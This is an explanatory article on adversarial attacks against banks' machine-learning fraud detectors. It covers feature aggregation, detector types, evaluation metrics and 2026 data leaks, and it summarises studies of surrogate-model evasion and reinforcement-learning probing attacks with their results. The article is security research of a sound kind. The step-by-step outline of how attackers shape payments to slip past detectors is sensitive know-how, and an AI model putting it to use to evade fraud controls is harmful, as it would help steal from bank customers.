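# Adversarial attacks on bank fraud detection: leaked account histories, manipulated transactions and error guarantees

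## How does a bank decide that a transaction looks suspicious?

Banks screen payments for fraud, meaning payments that a criminal made from someone else's account or tricked the account holder into making. Checking every payment by hand would cost too much, so banks overwhelmingly leave the first screening to machine-learning models, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *FraudBench*, a benchmark of attacks on financial models. These models, called fraud detectors, give each transaction a score for how likely it is to be fraudulent. An adversarial attack on a fraud detector is a deliberate attempt to make its scores wrong, usually by tailoring the details of a payment to the model.

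A wrong score can let fraud through, and the customer or the bank then loses money. It can also lead the detector to flag a genuine payment, which may delay an honest customer and waste an analyst's time. An attacker can try to cause either error, and a defence against one may do little against the other.

Fraud losses are large in total but a very small share of all payments. Across the European Economic Area, fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). That was about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. In Ireland, payment fraud rose by 27% to €179 million in 2025 (Central Bank of Ireland, 2026). Austria's central bank reports a preliminary figure of €50.8 million for the first half of 2026, up from €45.2 million a year earlier (OeNB, 2026).

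Fraud figures for the United Kingdom usually come from UK Finance, a trade body. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the payment, and £576.4 million was authorised fraud, in which a criminal deceives the account holder into sending the money. Banks stopped a further £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 attempted. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which uses UK Finance data, reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were £659.5 million, 8% more than a year earlier. Authorised fraud accounted for the whole rise, growing by 22% while unauthorised fraud fell slightly. Authorised fraud is harder to detect because the real customer logs in, typically from their usual device, so many of the technical signs of a stolen account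 are missing.

### From a transfer to a score

When a customer submits a bank transfer, the bank receives a raw transaction, which contains the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and some connection details, such as the internet address and its country. A transfer of €1,400 can be normal for one customer but unusual for another, so the bank combines the new transaction with the customer's past ones to compute aggregated features, such as the number of payments in the last day or the sum spent in 30 days. The detector receives these features and a few values directly from the raw transaction, such as the amount.

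In an invented example of the arithmetic, a customer opens an account on 1 June and makes four payments: €700 for rent on 2 June, then €60, €40 and €120, the last on 18 June. On the morning of 20 June she pays a regular supplier €80. That afternoon a transfer of €1,400 goes from the account to a recipient she has never paid. On 22 June she pays a familiar shop €100. In the table, each payment's count and sum include that payment, and the last column compares it with the mean of all earlier payments.

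| Payment | Count, 1 day | Sum, 30 days | Distance from the customer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80, 20 June, morning | 1 | €1,000 | €150 below |
| €1,400, 20 June, afternoon | 2 | €2,400 | €1,200 above |
| €100, 22 June | 1 | €2,500 | €300 below |

The €1,400 transfer stands out in every column and also changes the row beneath it. Without it, the €100 payment would have had a 30-day sum of €1,100 and been only €100 from the mean. A fraud that goes through therefore alters the features of the customer's later, genuine payments. It also raises her mean, here from €200 to €400, so the next large payment looks less unusual.

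Real detectors use more features than this. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues built theirs on two anonymised datasets from a banking group and chose three sets of around thirty features each. The sets contain counts, sums and means over periods from an hour to a month, some for the whole account and others for a single recipient, recipient country or internet address. Yes-or-no features record whether the customer has paid this recipient or connected from this address before.

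The detector computes a score from these features, and the bank acts on a transaction if its score is high enough. In practice, that threshold depends largely on how many transactions the bank has the staff to inspect. Carminati and colleagues assume that a bank can inspect about 1% of each month's transactions, so they flag the 1% with the highest scores and let the rest through. Analysts then judge which of the flagged transactions are fraudulent.

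Under such a rule, whether a transaction is flagged depends partly on the other transactions that month. A burst of crude, high-scoring frauds can push a subtler one out of the top 1%, and so can a burst of odd-looking genuine payments. A bank that has to accept or stop a transfer within seconds cannot wait to rank a whole month of transactions. It needs a fixed threshold, which it can set using earlier scores, and the number of flags then varies with the transactions that come in.

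### The models behind the score

Most models in this field learn from past transactions that the bank has labelled as fraudulent or genuine.

Logistic regression is the simplest of them. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A total of zero gives a score of one half, and a strongly negative total gives a score close to zero. Training finds the weights that best fit the labels. The method is easy to inspect but rigid, because a high amount adds the same quantity to *z* whether the recipient is new or familiar, unless somebody adds a feature for that combination.

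A decision tree combines features through a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether the recipient is new and, if so, whether the amount is more than €1,000 above the customer's mean. Each path through the questions ends in a verdict. Single trees tend to learn chance patterns in their training data, so a random forest uses hundreds of them. Each tree learns from a random sample of the transactions and a random selection of the features, and the forest's score is the share of trees whose verdict is "fraud".

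Gradient-boosted trees are also a collection of trees, but training builds them one after another. Each new tree learns to correct the errors left by the combined output of the earlier trees. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs for training them, and Zeng and colleagues describe gradient-boosted trees as a common choice in working fraud systems.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training uses the gradient to adjust all the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Many attacks on neural networks apply the same calculation to the input, to find the direction in which a small change to a transaction would lower its score. This doesn't work on trees, because their scores change in jumps. A small change to the amount usually has no effect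 unless it crosses the boundary set by one of the tree's questions.

An anomaly detector works without examples of fraud. It learns what normal transactions look like and scores each transaction by how much it differs from them. The standard example, the isolation forest, picks a random feature and cuts the data at a random value between that feature's smallest and largest, then repeats this until each transaction is separated from the rest. Unusual transactions need few cuts. In the invented account, the payments up to and including the large transfer run from €40 to €1,400, with nothing between €700 and €1,400. A single random cut on the amount therefore has about an even chance of landing in that gap and isolating the €1,400 transfer. The €80 payment has neighbours on both sides, at €60 and €120, so it needs at least two cuts. The algorithm builds many trees of random cuts and gives the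 highest scores to the transactions that need the fewest cuts on average.

A model trained on labelled fraud can be very good at finding similar fraud, but it may miss a scheme unlike any in its data. An anomaly detector doesn't need past examples of a scheme, but it measures how unusual a payment is, and most unusual payments are honest, such as a deposit on a flat or payment for a holiday or a new car. It also gives a low score to fraud that imitates the customer's habits. Some systems combine the two approaches. Carminati and colleagues test one in which an unsupervised model ranks the transactions, analysts review those at the top, and a random forest learns from the analysts' verdicts.

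### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions in a month, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. Its detector flags 1% of the transactions, or 10,000, including 800 of the frauds. The other 9,200 flagged transactions are genuine, and the remaining 200 frauds go through.

Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The other 200 frauds pass unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, here 800 out of 10,000, or 8%. The other 92% are false discoveries, which put genuine customers under suspicion. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate (FDR), which some statistical methods guarantee to keep below a target.

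Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless here. A detector that never flags anything would be correct on 99.9% of the transactions, which is higher than the 99.06% achieved by the detector in the example.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. If the bank in the example flagged only the 2,000 highest-scoring transactions, it might catch 500 frauds, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and PR-AUC is the area under that curve. It measures how well a detector ranks frauds above genuine payments without relying on a single threshold. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random ranking has a PR-AUC of roughly the fraud rate, 0.001 in the example. A value of 0.3 can therefore be a strong result in fraud detection, although it would be poor on data with equal numbers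 of frauds and genuine payments. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC as their main measure for this reason.

The detectors that Carminati and colleagues trained show how far accuracy can mislead. These are their scores on validation data, before any attack:

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 70.9% | 96.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.6% | 69.0% | 93.6% |
| Neural network | 99.5% | 63.9% | 86.7% |
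| Logistic regression | 98.9% | 34.1% | 46.2% |
| Banksealer | 98.4% | 8.5% | 11.5% |

Banksealer, a system that builds statistical profiles of each customer's habits, was in use at the bank that supplied the data. Its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the random forest's, but it detected only about one fraud in nine. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Banksealer because the researchers could not tune it and kept the analysts' settings, which mainly treated transactions from abroad as suspicious. The datasets also contained no real fraud, so the researchers added synthetic frauds, modelled with domain experts on typical attacks. The supervised detectors were trained on frauds of the same design.

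The high precision in the upper rows also calls for some caution, because the researchers made about 1% of the transactions fraudulent, roughly as many as the analysts could review, and real fraud is rarer. Open Banking, the UK body for services that connect to customers' bank accounts, puts the 2025 rate at around one in 2,500 payments across the wider payments industry, and the Central Bank of Ireland at about one in 10,000. At one in 2,500, a million transactions contain 400 frauds, so a bank that flags 10,000 of them cannot exceed a precision of 4%, even if it catches every fraud. The public card-fraud datasets that Zeng and colleagues use have fraud shares from 0.17% to 3.5%, well above these national rates. Precision figures in research papers will therefore usually be higher than a bank could expect from the same model on its own transactions.

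Because fraud is rare, a model also has few examples to learn from, and the labels arrive late. A customer may notice a stolen card within days, but the victim of an investment or romance scam can take years to realise what has happened and report it. UK Finance warns that many of the cases it logged in 2025 probably began some time earlier. Until the victim reports the scam, the bank's records show the payments as genuine, and any model trained on those records learns to treat similar payments as genuine. UK Finance adds that these scams often begin with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to spot.

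A bank also cannot wait for the labels to become more reliable before it retrains its model. Customers change jobs, move house and take up new ways of paying, so a model of last year's normal behaviour becomes outdated. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues conclude in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) that a fraud detection system has to adapt continuously. The bank therefore has to retrain on recent data, even though their labels are the least reliable.

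### Evasion, poisoning and the trouble with borrowed methods

Researchers distinguish two main kinds of adversarial attack for getting fraud past a detector. In an evasion attack, the attacker shapes a fraudulent transaction so that a trained detector passes it as genuine, without changing the detector. In a poisoning attack, the attacker gets misleading examples into the data the bank later uses to retrain the detector, so the retrained detector performs worse.

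Lunghi and colleagues regard evasion as a more pressing danger for banks than tampering with the training data. They argue that outsiders can seldom reach that data, and that a payment system handles so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough to shift the model. This argument is stronger for attacks that try to swamp the data than for a slower kind, in which frauds that nobody has reported enter the training set marked as genuine because labels arrive late.

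An attacker can also try to cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Lunghi and colleagues describe attacks on availability, in which the attacker provokes false alarms until the system can no longer do its job. A bank that can review only 1% of transactions has little spare capacity to handle these extra alarms.

Most methods for evasion attacks come from image recognition and do not transfer directly to fraud detection. To fool an image classifier, the attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, using the gradient to choose the direction of each change. This works because the attacker controls every pixel and the classifier receives the pixels exactly as the attacker set them.

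The attacker submits a raw transaction, but the bank's detector receives aggregated features. An image-style method would return aggregated features with a low score, and the attacker would then have to find a raw transaction that produces them. Carminati and colleagues point out that often no such transaction exists, because the features depend on one another. For example, if the 1-day count is 1, the 1-day sum must equal the amount of the payment. A method that adjusts each number separately can easily return a record with a count of 1, an amount of €50 and a 1-day sum of €900, which no sequence of payments can produce.

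Even before aggregation, the attacker can control only a few parts of a transaction. The money has to reach an account that the attacker can use, which fixes the recipient, and in the setting that Carminati and colleagues study, the attacker can freely choose only the amount and the time. The data format adds further constraints. An amount must be positive, and a payment must have a single type, whereas a gradient method might return 0.6 of one type and 0.4 of another. If the detector is a collection of decision trees, it has no gradient for such a method to follow.

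These obstacles prevent an attacker from using image attacks directly. The attacker can instead start with raw transactions that a customer could really submit, compute the aggregated features for each one, and estimate which ones the bank's detector would pass. This works better the more the attacker knows about the detector and about the account's earlier payments, since every aggregated feature depends on those payments.

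## What can an attacker do with leaked account histories?

An attacker needs earlier payments to estimate how a detector will score a new one, and leaked data can supply them. One customer's recent payments help with different steps of an attack than the payments of many thousands of customers, which are much harder to obtain.

### One customer's history, or a whole customer base

An attacker who has an account's recent history can compute the same features for a transfer as the bank does. In the earlier invented example, the list of five payments, totalling €1,000, that the customer made before the €1,400 transfer would be enough. The list also shows whom she pays and how often. It doesn't show how the bank's detector would score the transfer, because that depends on how other customers behave and on the frauds the detector learned from.

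Gaps in the history make the attacker's calculations wrong. If the attacker's copy began on 3 June, it would lack the €700 rent payment, so the 30-day sum before the transfer would be €300 instead of €1,000, and the mean would be €75 instead of €200. Thirty days after the leak, none of the leaked payments falls within a 30-day window, so the attacker needs the customer's newer payments too. The old payments can still be partly used to compute features that cover the account's whole past, such as whether the customer has ever paid a given recipient.

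A bulk dataset holds months of transactions from thousands of customers. An attacker can use it to learn what is ordinary across a customer base, such as how often people pay someone new and how much their payments usually differ from their own mean. The attacker can also use it to train a surrogate detector, which imitates the bank's. The dataset doesn't have to include the intended victim or even come from the same bank, although Carminati and colleagues expect the attack to work better if it does. Most supervised models also need examples of fraud, which the attacker has to invent if the leaked records contain none.

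To make a payment, an attacker with either kind of leak must also be able to submit transfers from the victim's account. Anyone who can do that can normally read the account's recent history in the banking app, so a separately leaked history adds little. Bulk data are harder to get, and Carminati and colleagues call access to them the hardest of their assumptions to satisfy, because banks rarely release their data.

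### Leaks in 2026

In September 2026 the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who posed as officials using a genuine government email address. *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026) reports that the notices to customers list bank statements, withdrawal records and transaction histories among the exposed data. Roughly 680 customers were affected, according to *Revolut's breach began with a stolen government password* (Pape, 2026).

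These are detailed histories of individual accounts, but they would make a poor training set. They cover only 680 accounts, and the fraudsters appear to have picked wealthy people, many of them in cryptocurrency businesses, whose payments probably differ from those of most customers. The people who claimed responsibility for the attack said they wanted Revolut to pay them to keep the data private. Martin mentions no attempt to use the histories against a fraud detector.

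In the other large case of 2026, an accident on 12 March let customers of Lloyds Banking Group see other people's transactions in their banking apps. The bank explained what happened in a letter to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, published as *Correspondence from Lloyds Banking Group in response to Chair's letter* (Treasury Committee, 2026). Computer Weekly quotes the bank as saying that an overnight IT change had introduced a software defect. *Nearly half a million customers hit by Lloyds IT glitch* (Kalia, 2026) reports that up to 447,936 customers were affected. Retail Banker International adds that 114,182 users opened transactions that were not theirs, which could reveal account details, national insurance numbers and payment references.

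The leaked data appeared in pieces on the screens of more than 100,000 people, so someone would have had to combine the pieces to get a usable dataset. Data from half a million customers would be plenty to train a surrogate detector. The committee's chair asked Lloyds what it had done to get people to delete any copies they had made.

Many bank breaches expose no transactions. In December 2026 hackers obtained identity data and account numbers from the French bank BRED, affecting fewer than 3% of its 1.7 million customers (Antoniuk, 2026, *Cyberattack on French bank BRED exposes customer data, disrupts transactions*). Criminals can misuse such data in other ways, but they can't compute a 30-day sum from it. For the attacks in this section, the number of customers in a breach matters less than whether the stolen files contain dated payments with amounts.

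### What the attacker knows

Carminati and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge with five items:

- *D*, the data on which the bank trained its detector
- *X*, the set of features, including how the bank aggregates transactions
- *f*, the learning algorithm, such as a random forest
- *w*, the parameters of the trained model, such as the weights in a logistic regression, and the settings used to train it
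- *H*, the victim's past transactions

The first four items also appear in earlier work on attacks against machine learning. The researchers added the fifth, the victim's history, because aggregated features make no sense without it. They then combined the five items into four levels of knowledge.

| Level | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters | Victim's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
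| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Grey-box | No | Yes | No | No | One month |
| Black-box with data | Yes | No | No | No | Full |
| Black-box | No | No | No | No | One month |

A "no" in the training data column means only that the attacker lacks the data used to train this particular detector. All four attackers have a bulk dataset of bank transactions, and the black-box attacker's is either an old leak from the same bank or a dataset from another bank. "Black-box" therefore describes a better-equipped attacker here than in most machine learning research, where it often means someone who can only submit inputs and observe the results.

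The white-box attacker might be an insider, such as an intern who has collected all the information. The researchers include this attacker as a worst case, not because they think it likely. The two middle levels can't be ranked by knowledge, because a grey-box attacker knows how the bank computes its features but lacks its data, while a "black-box with data" attacker has the data but doesn't know how the bank computes its features. Comparing them shows which is more important to keep secret.

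One month of account history usually contains few payments. Among customers with more than five payments a month, the median was 11. A few very active accounts raised the average to about 18.

### The forerunner: imitating a customer

The same research group, at the Politecnico di Milano, had earlier attacked Banksealer, the profiling system used by the bank that supplied the group's data. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes this mimicry attack, in which the attacker knows how Banksealer works and has a good approximation of the victim's normal behaviour.

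Banksealer ranks transactions by a risk value:

risk = amount × anomaly score

It also sets limits for each customer on the total amount paid and the number of payments per day and per month. Each limit is the customer's mean plus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. The mimicry attack uses the gap this leaves between the customer's normal activity and the level that triggers an alarm. The attacker solves an optimisation problem, choosing amounts and times that maximise the total stolen while keeping the risk of each payment below a chosen position in the ranking and the totals within the limits.

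The attack pushed frauds well down the ranking. For customers with enough past transactions to give a reliable profile, 81% of a mixture of ordinary frauds injected by the researchers landed in the top 1%, compared with only 19% to 20% of about 100 mimicry frauds. Analysts who reviewed the top 5%, some 3,000 transactions, would have found all the mimicry frauds, but only 5% to 8% of the transactions they reviewed would have been fraudulent. When customers with short histories were included, analysts had to review the top 11%.

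When the researchers injected about 10,000 mimicry frauds, 82% to 90% of the top 1% was fraudulent, again for customers with reliable profiles. But the top 1% was only large enough to hold 3% to 4% of the frauds.

The 2018 study also compared individual customer profiles with a single profile for all customers. Individual profiles force an attacker to work out the limits again for each victim, instead of working them out once and reusing them against anyone. The researchers thought the attack was difficult in either case, because it requires the customer's entire history and a good estimate of Banksealer's settings. They considered the settings much harder to obtain than the history.

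### The surrogate attack

The attack that Carminati and colleagues published in 2020 avoids the need to know the settings. The attacker replaces the bank's detector with a surrogate detector learned from data. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The attacker computes aggregated features for the transactions in the bulk dataset and trains a surrogate detector on them. The researchers used random forests, except at the white-box level, and added synthetic frauds to the genuine transactions.
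2. For a given victim, the attacker draws up candidate raw transactions that differ only in amount and time.
3. The attacker combines each candidate with the victim's history, computes its aggregated features and runs them through the surrogate detector.
4. The attacker discards every candidate that the surrogate detector labels as fraud and submits the rest.

The search starts from raw transactions and needs no gradient, so it avoids the obstacles that stop image-style methods. Its success depends on transferability, the tendency of an input misclassified by one model to be misclassified by another trained for the same task.

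The attacker can adjust how strict the surrogate detector is. A stricter threshold lets fewer planned frauds through, but the bank is less likely to flag the ones that pass. The share that passes, which the paper calls the injection rate, explains some of the stranger results.

For comparison, the researchers also tested gradient methods. They gave an imagined insider the unrealistic advantage of altering aggregated features directly, without finding a real payment that would produce them. They computed three standard attacks on a neural network, then tested the altered frauds on a random forest. The two best attacks fooled the neural network in 98% to 99% of cases, but they transferred badly to the random forest, which misclassified only 16.1% of the resulting frauds. The attacks also required large changes to the features.

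A later master's thesis from the same university, Biarese's *AdvBench*, supports the same conclusion. It adapted gradient methods to bank transfers and compared them with attacks that use only the surrogate detector's verdicts. The gradient methods stole far less money, except when the attacker knew everything. They submitted too few transactions, although those they did submit were better at evading detection. Biarese attributes the shortfall to a less precise surrogate detector. In the thesis, the bank also retrains its detector every two weeks, so undetected frauds can affect later versions of the detector.

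### The experiment

The 2020 paper was, to its researchers' knowledge, the first to apply these techniques to fraud detection. The only earlier security test they could cite was their own mimicry attack. Their two datasets came from one Italian banking group. One contains 548,833 transactions by 53,243 customers from January 2012 to August 2013, and the other contains 470,801 transactions by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015.

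The simulated bank trained its detectors on the newer dataset up to January 2015, and the attacks took place in February. The black-box and grey-box attackers trained their surrogate detectors on the older dataset and had the victim's transactions from January. The "black-box with data" attacker used the bank's training data.

The researchers attacked six systems: the five detectors compared earlier and the combined system in which a random forest learns from analysts' verdicts. Each flagged the top 1% of transactions. The researchers chose victims at random among customers with at least five transactions, repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

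They tried three strategies, each with 1,600 planned frauds:

| Amount of each fraud | Frauds per victim | Victims | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,500 | 20 | 80 | €4 million |
| €10,000 | 10 | 160 | €16 million |
| €15,000 | 5 | 320 | €24 million |

All three strategies assume victims with a lot of money to take, from €50,000 to €100,000 each. The planned totals also differ by a factor of six, although the paper describes them as equal. The €15,000 strategy would therefore take the most money even if every strategy succeeded equally often. It also took the largest share of its planned total in the black-box attack on the random forest, at 34%, compared with 16% for the €2,500 strategy and 17% for the €10,000 strategy. One plausible reason is that five frauds leave fewer traces in an account's counts and sums than twenty.

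The evasion rate is the share of submitted frauds that the bank's detector passes as genuine. The researchers calculated it for each victim and then averaged over victims, so multiplying it by the number of frauds doesn't give the money stolen. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks that the bank detects, with all the frauds against one victim counted as a single attack. An attacker can have a high evasion rate and still face a high attack detection rate, since one flagged payment may be enough to expose the rest.

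These are the results for the €15,000 strategy, against the random forest and the logistic regression:

| Level | Detector | Evasion rate | Attack detection rate | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Random forest | 62% | 68% | €8.1 million |
| Black-box | Logistic regression | 98% | 5% | €16.2 million |
| Black-box with data | Random forest | 59% | 66% | €6.3 million |
| Black-box with data | Logistic regression | 98% | 4% | €13.8 million |
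| Grey-box | Random forest | 65% | 66% | €8.3 million |
| Grey-box | Logistic regression | 100% | 0% | €16.4 million |
| White-box | Random forest | 100% | 0% | €7.7 million |
| White-box | Logistic regression | 100% | 0% | €23.2 million |

### Partial knowledge helped little

Knowing the bank's features or having its training data made surprisingly little difference. Against the random forest, the black-box attacker, who had an old dataset, achieved evasion rates of 60% to 63% across the three strategies. The grey-box attacker, who knew the features, achieved 52% to 65%. The attacker with the bank's own training data did slightly worse than the black-box attacker in all three strategies, at 57% to 59%. Knowing the features didn't consistently help against the neural network either. The black-box attacker's rates for the three strategies were 85%, 89% and 88%, and the grey-box attacker's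 were 88%, 85% and 93%.

The experiment is too narrow to show that a bank gains little by keeping its features secret. Both datasets came from the same banking group and contained synthetic frauds of the same design, so the old dataset was already a good substitute for the new one. An attacker with data from a different bank, or with a wrong idea of what the bank's past frauds looked like, might gain much more from learning the real features.

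The combined system with analysts' verdicts was also an exception in the experiment. Knowing the features raised the evasion rate against it by 6 to 10 percentage points in every strategy. In the €10,000 strategy, the attack detection rate fell from 83% to 49%, and the money stolen rose from €2.3 million to €3.7 million.

### Full knowledge made attacks safer, but not always richer

The white-box attacker had an evasion rate of 100% against all six detectors. The setup nearly guarantees this result, because the attacker's surrogate detector is a copy of the bank's, so a payment that passes one also passes the other. The researchers also set the threshold cautiously enough to leave no exceptions.

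The injection rate is more informative, because it measures the share of planned frauds that had at least one version the detector would pass. It was 97% to 99% for the logistic regression but only 31% to 39% for the random forest, so even an attacker who knew everything about the random forest had to give up most of the planned frauds.

This explains why, in the table's €15,000 strategy, the white-box attacker made slightly less money against the random forest than the black-box attacker did, despite having full knowledge (€7.7 million compared with €8.1 million). The black-box attacker submitted about 70% of the planned frauds and lost many of them, while the white-box attacker submitted 32% and lost none. The gap was larger for other detectors. The white-box attacker made €6.6 million against the combined system, compared with €11.8 million for the black-box attacker, and €5.3 million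 against Banksealer, compared with €11.7 million.

In the other two strategies, full knowledge did increase the amount stolen against the random forest, from €0.65 million to €1.6 million in the €2,500 strategy and from €2.7 million to €5.0 million in the €10,000 strategy. An attacker with full knowledge could also accept some risk, submit more frauds and perhaps steal more. The white-box figures are therefore an upper limit on the evasion rate but not on the bank's losses.

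Banksealer had the worst scores of the six detectors before any attack, but it lost the least money in the €10,000 and €15,000 strategies. A fully informed attacker got only 22% of the planned frauds past it, probably because its risk value rises in proportion to the amount, which makes large payments hard to hide. With payments of €2,500, the injection rate rose to 97%.

### Why the random forest held up better

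Carminati and colleagues report evasion rates of 60% to 100% in their abstract, but some of their detailed results are lower. The lowest is 45%, for the combined system in the €2,500 strategy, against the attacker with the bank's training data. The lowest for the random forest is 52%, in the €10,000 strategy at the grey-box level. The upper end of the range comes mostly from the logistic regression, which passed 98% to 100% of the submitted frauds in every attack.

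The logistic regression had already missed more than half of the synthetic frauds in the validation data, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. In the attack, the surrogate detector removed the most suspicious candidates, and most of the rest were too subtle for a model that can only add up weighted features. The random forest had caught nearly all of the validation frauds. It responds to combinations of features, which gives a fraud fewer ways to look normal.

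But better detection of ordinary fraud can't fully explain the random forest's advantage. XGBoost was nearly as good on the validation data, yet it let through 80% to 87% of the black-box attacker's frauds, compared with 60% to 63% for the random forest. The surrogate detector was also a random forest, so a difference in model type can't explain the advantage either.

Majority voting among separately trained trees may have helped the random forest resist evasion, since a fraud has to get past most of them. The combined system also ends in a random forest, and it had the lowest evasion rate of all six systems in the €2,500 strategy at every level below white-box. But its advantage shrank when the frauds were larger and fewer, and against the black-box attacker its evasion rate rose from 54% in the €2,500 strategy to 84% in the €15,000 one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the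 algorithm from that of its settings, so the results favor this random forest over the alternatives tested but don't establish a general ranking.

The choice of detector mattered much more than the attacker's partial knowledge. In the black-box attacks, the bank using a random forest lost 28% to 50% as much as the bank using logistic regression.

### The researchers' own doubts

Carminati and colleagues regard the risk of detection as a serious deterrent, since detection can lead to prosecution. Against the random forest, the black-box attack on a given victim had at least a 68% chance of detection, which rose to 84% in the €10,000 strategy and 93% in the €2,500 strategy.

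Each additional fraud against a customer gives the bank another chance to detect the attack. In the €15,000 strategy, the attacker submitted an average of about three and a half frauds per victim. If each had an independent 62% chance of passing, the whole series would get through only about one time in five. In the experiment it got through about one time in three, perhaps because frauds against the same customer tend to pass or fail together. But the bank may notice the fourth payment only after the first three have gone through, which is how it could lose €8.1 million even though the random forest detected two thirds of the attacks.

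The researchers also note that their frauds were synthetic and that both datasets came from the same bank, so they could not test whether the attack would transfer between banks. They think the results may underestimate real detectors, because a bank has more training data and can retrain regularly. The shared design of the synthetic frauds may also have led to an underestimate, since the attacker's surrogate detector and its target learned to detect the same kind of fraud.

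The researchers don't report false alarms. They leave them to future work, noting that a detector that resists evasion might be costly if it also flags many genuine payments. Their fixed review budget links false alarms to missed frauds. If a bank always flags 1% of its transactions, each fraud that drops out of the top 1% is replaced by another transaction, usually a genuine one. Successful evasion would then lose the bank money to fraud and also waste reviews on genuine payments, even though the attacker never set out to cause false alarms.

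The study lists getting a bulk dataset as the first obstacle. Banks guard their transaction records closely, and every attack in the study, including the black-box one, began with hundreds of thousands of these records.

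## Can an attacker succeed without the bank's data?

An attacker without leaked records can submit payments and see which ones the bank accepts, or develop an attack on a different model and hope it also works on the bank's. If the detector reads a customer's whole sequence of payments, the attacker can also add harmless-looking purchases to that sequence. Researchers have tested all three methods, but only the trial-and-error attack used none of the bank's data. In the main tests of the other two, the attacker's model was trained on the same dataset as its target.

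The literature is small. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that researchers have largely ignored attacks on card fraud detection.

### Learning from refusals

Lunghi and colleagues (2023) sketched a brute-force attack in which a fraudster takes over a number of cards and makes payments with them to find out what the bank considers genuine. The bank blocks some of the cards, but a fraudster with enough cards might get past a detector that isn't state of the art. The paper gave no figures. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into an algorithm and measured how well it works.

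In this scenario, the attacker has stolen or cloned cards but, unlike someone with access to a banking app, can't see the cardholders' past payments. Card fraud detectors often also compute aggregated features for each terminal (a shop's card reader or online checkout). The attacker would need to know what other customers had paid there to calculate those features.

The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The researchers translate fraud into these terms as follows:

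- The state is the complete transaction as the bank will score it. The attacker sees only part of it, such as the card's brand, and doesn't see the aggregated features.
- The action is the attacker's choice of values for the features under their control, such as the amount.
- The reward is 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses.

Each payment is a separate round with its own known and hidden features. The program therefore learns which values tend to pass across all the histories it can't see, whereas the surrogate attack with leaked data plans a series of payments against one customer. The program keeps a probability distribution over the values it can choose, draws a payment from it, and then makes values like the accepted ones more likely. It also learns which values go together, since an amount that is ordinary in a luxury shop may look odd elsewhere.

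Each of these trials is an attempted fraud, and the attacker may lose a card if the bank refuses it. Attackers must therefore choose between using the first pattern that works and risking more cards to find a better one. Those who attack image classifiers usually avoid this problem because they can query the model many times about one picture before using the result. Lunghi (2025), in a doctoral thesis, tested some of the most common attacks from other fields and found that they performed poorly in fraud detection, where attackers know and control much less. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes a 2023 method that needs about 75% fewer queries because it changes only a few well-chosen features, but against a bank each remaining query would still be an attempted payment.

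The fraudster does have one advantage over someone attacking an image classifier, because the altered payment doesn't have to look normal to a person. The bank's staff see only the payments that the detector flags.

### A random forest resisted where a neural network failed

The researchers attacked a random forest and a neural network. Each model was paired with a fixed rule that blocked any transaction with a value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. This rule would also block honest payments with one unusual value. The data came from a simulator of cardholders and terminals, a public set of European card payments from 2013, and artificial classification problems unrelated to payments.

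For comparison, the researchers tested a simple form of mimicry, which fits a statistical distribution to genuine transactions and draws the attacker's values from it at random. It needs only a small amount of data, since 1,000 transactions worked about as well as the whole training set. The researchers tried several distributions and compared FRAUD-RLA with whichever did best in each setting, a choice a real attacker couldn't make in advance.

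The table gives evasion rates on the simulated data, averaged from the first attempt onwards. "Hidden" features are those the attacker can neither see nor change.

| Hidden features | Detector | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| None | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Customer's | Random forest | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
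| Customer's | Neural network | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| Customer's and terminal's | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Customer's and terminal's | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The last two rows come closest to the position of a real card thief. In these rows, the neural network passed nearly all of the attacker's transactions after a short period of learning, while the random forest passed 28%, hardly more than it did for random mimicry. Yet their recall on ordinary frauds was almost the same, at 82% for the forest and 81% for the network. A likely explanation is that the forest's output depended mostly on the hidden features, so the attacker's choices made little difference, whereas in the network a well-chosen amount could outweigh a suspicious history.

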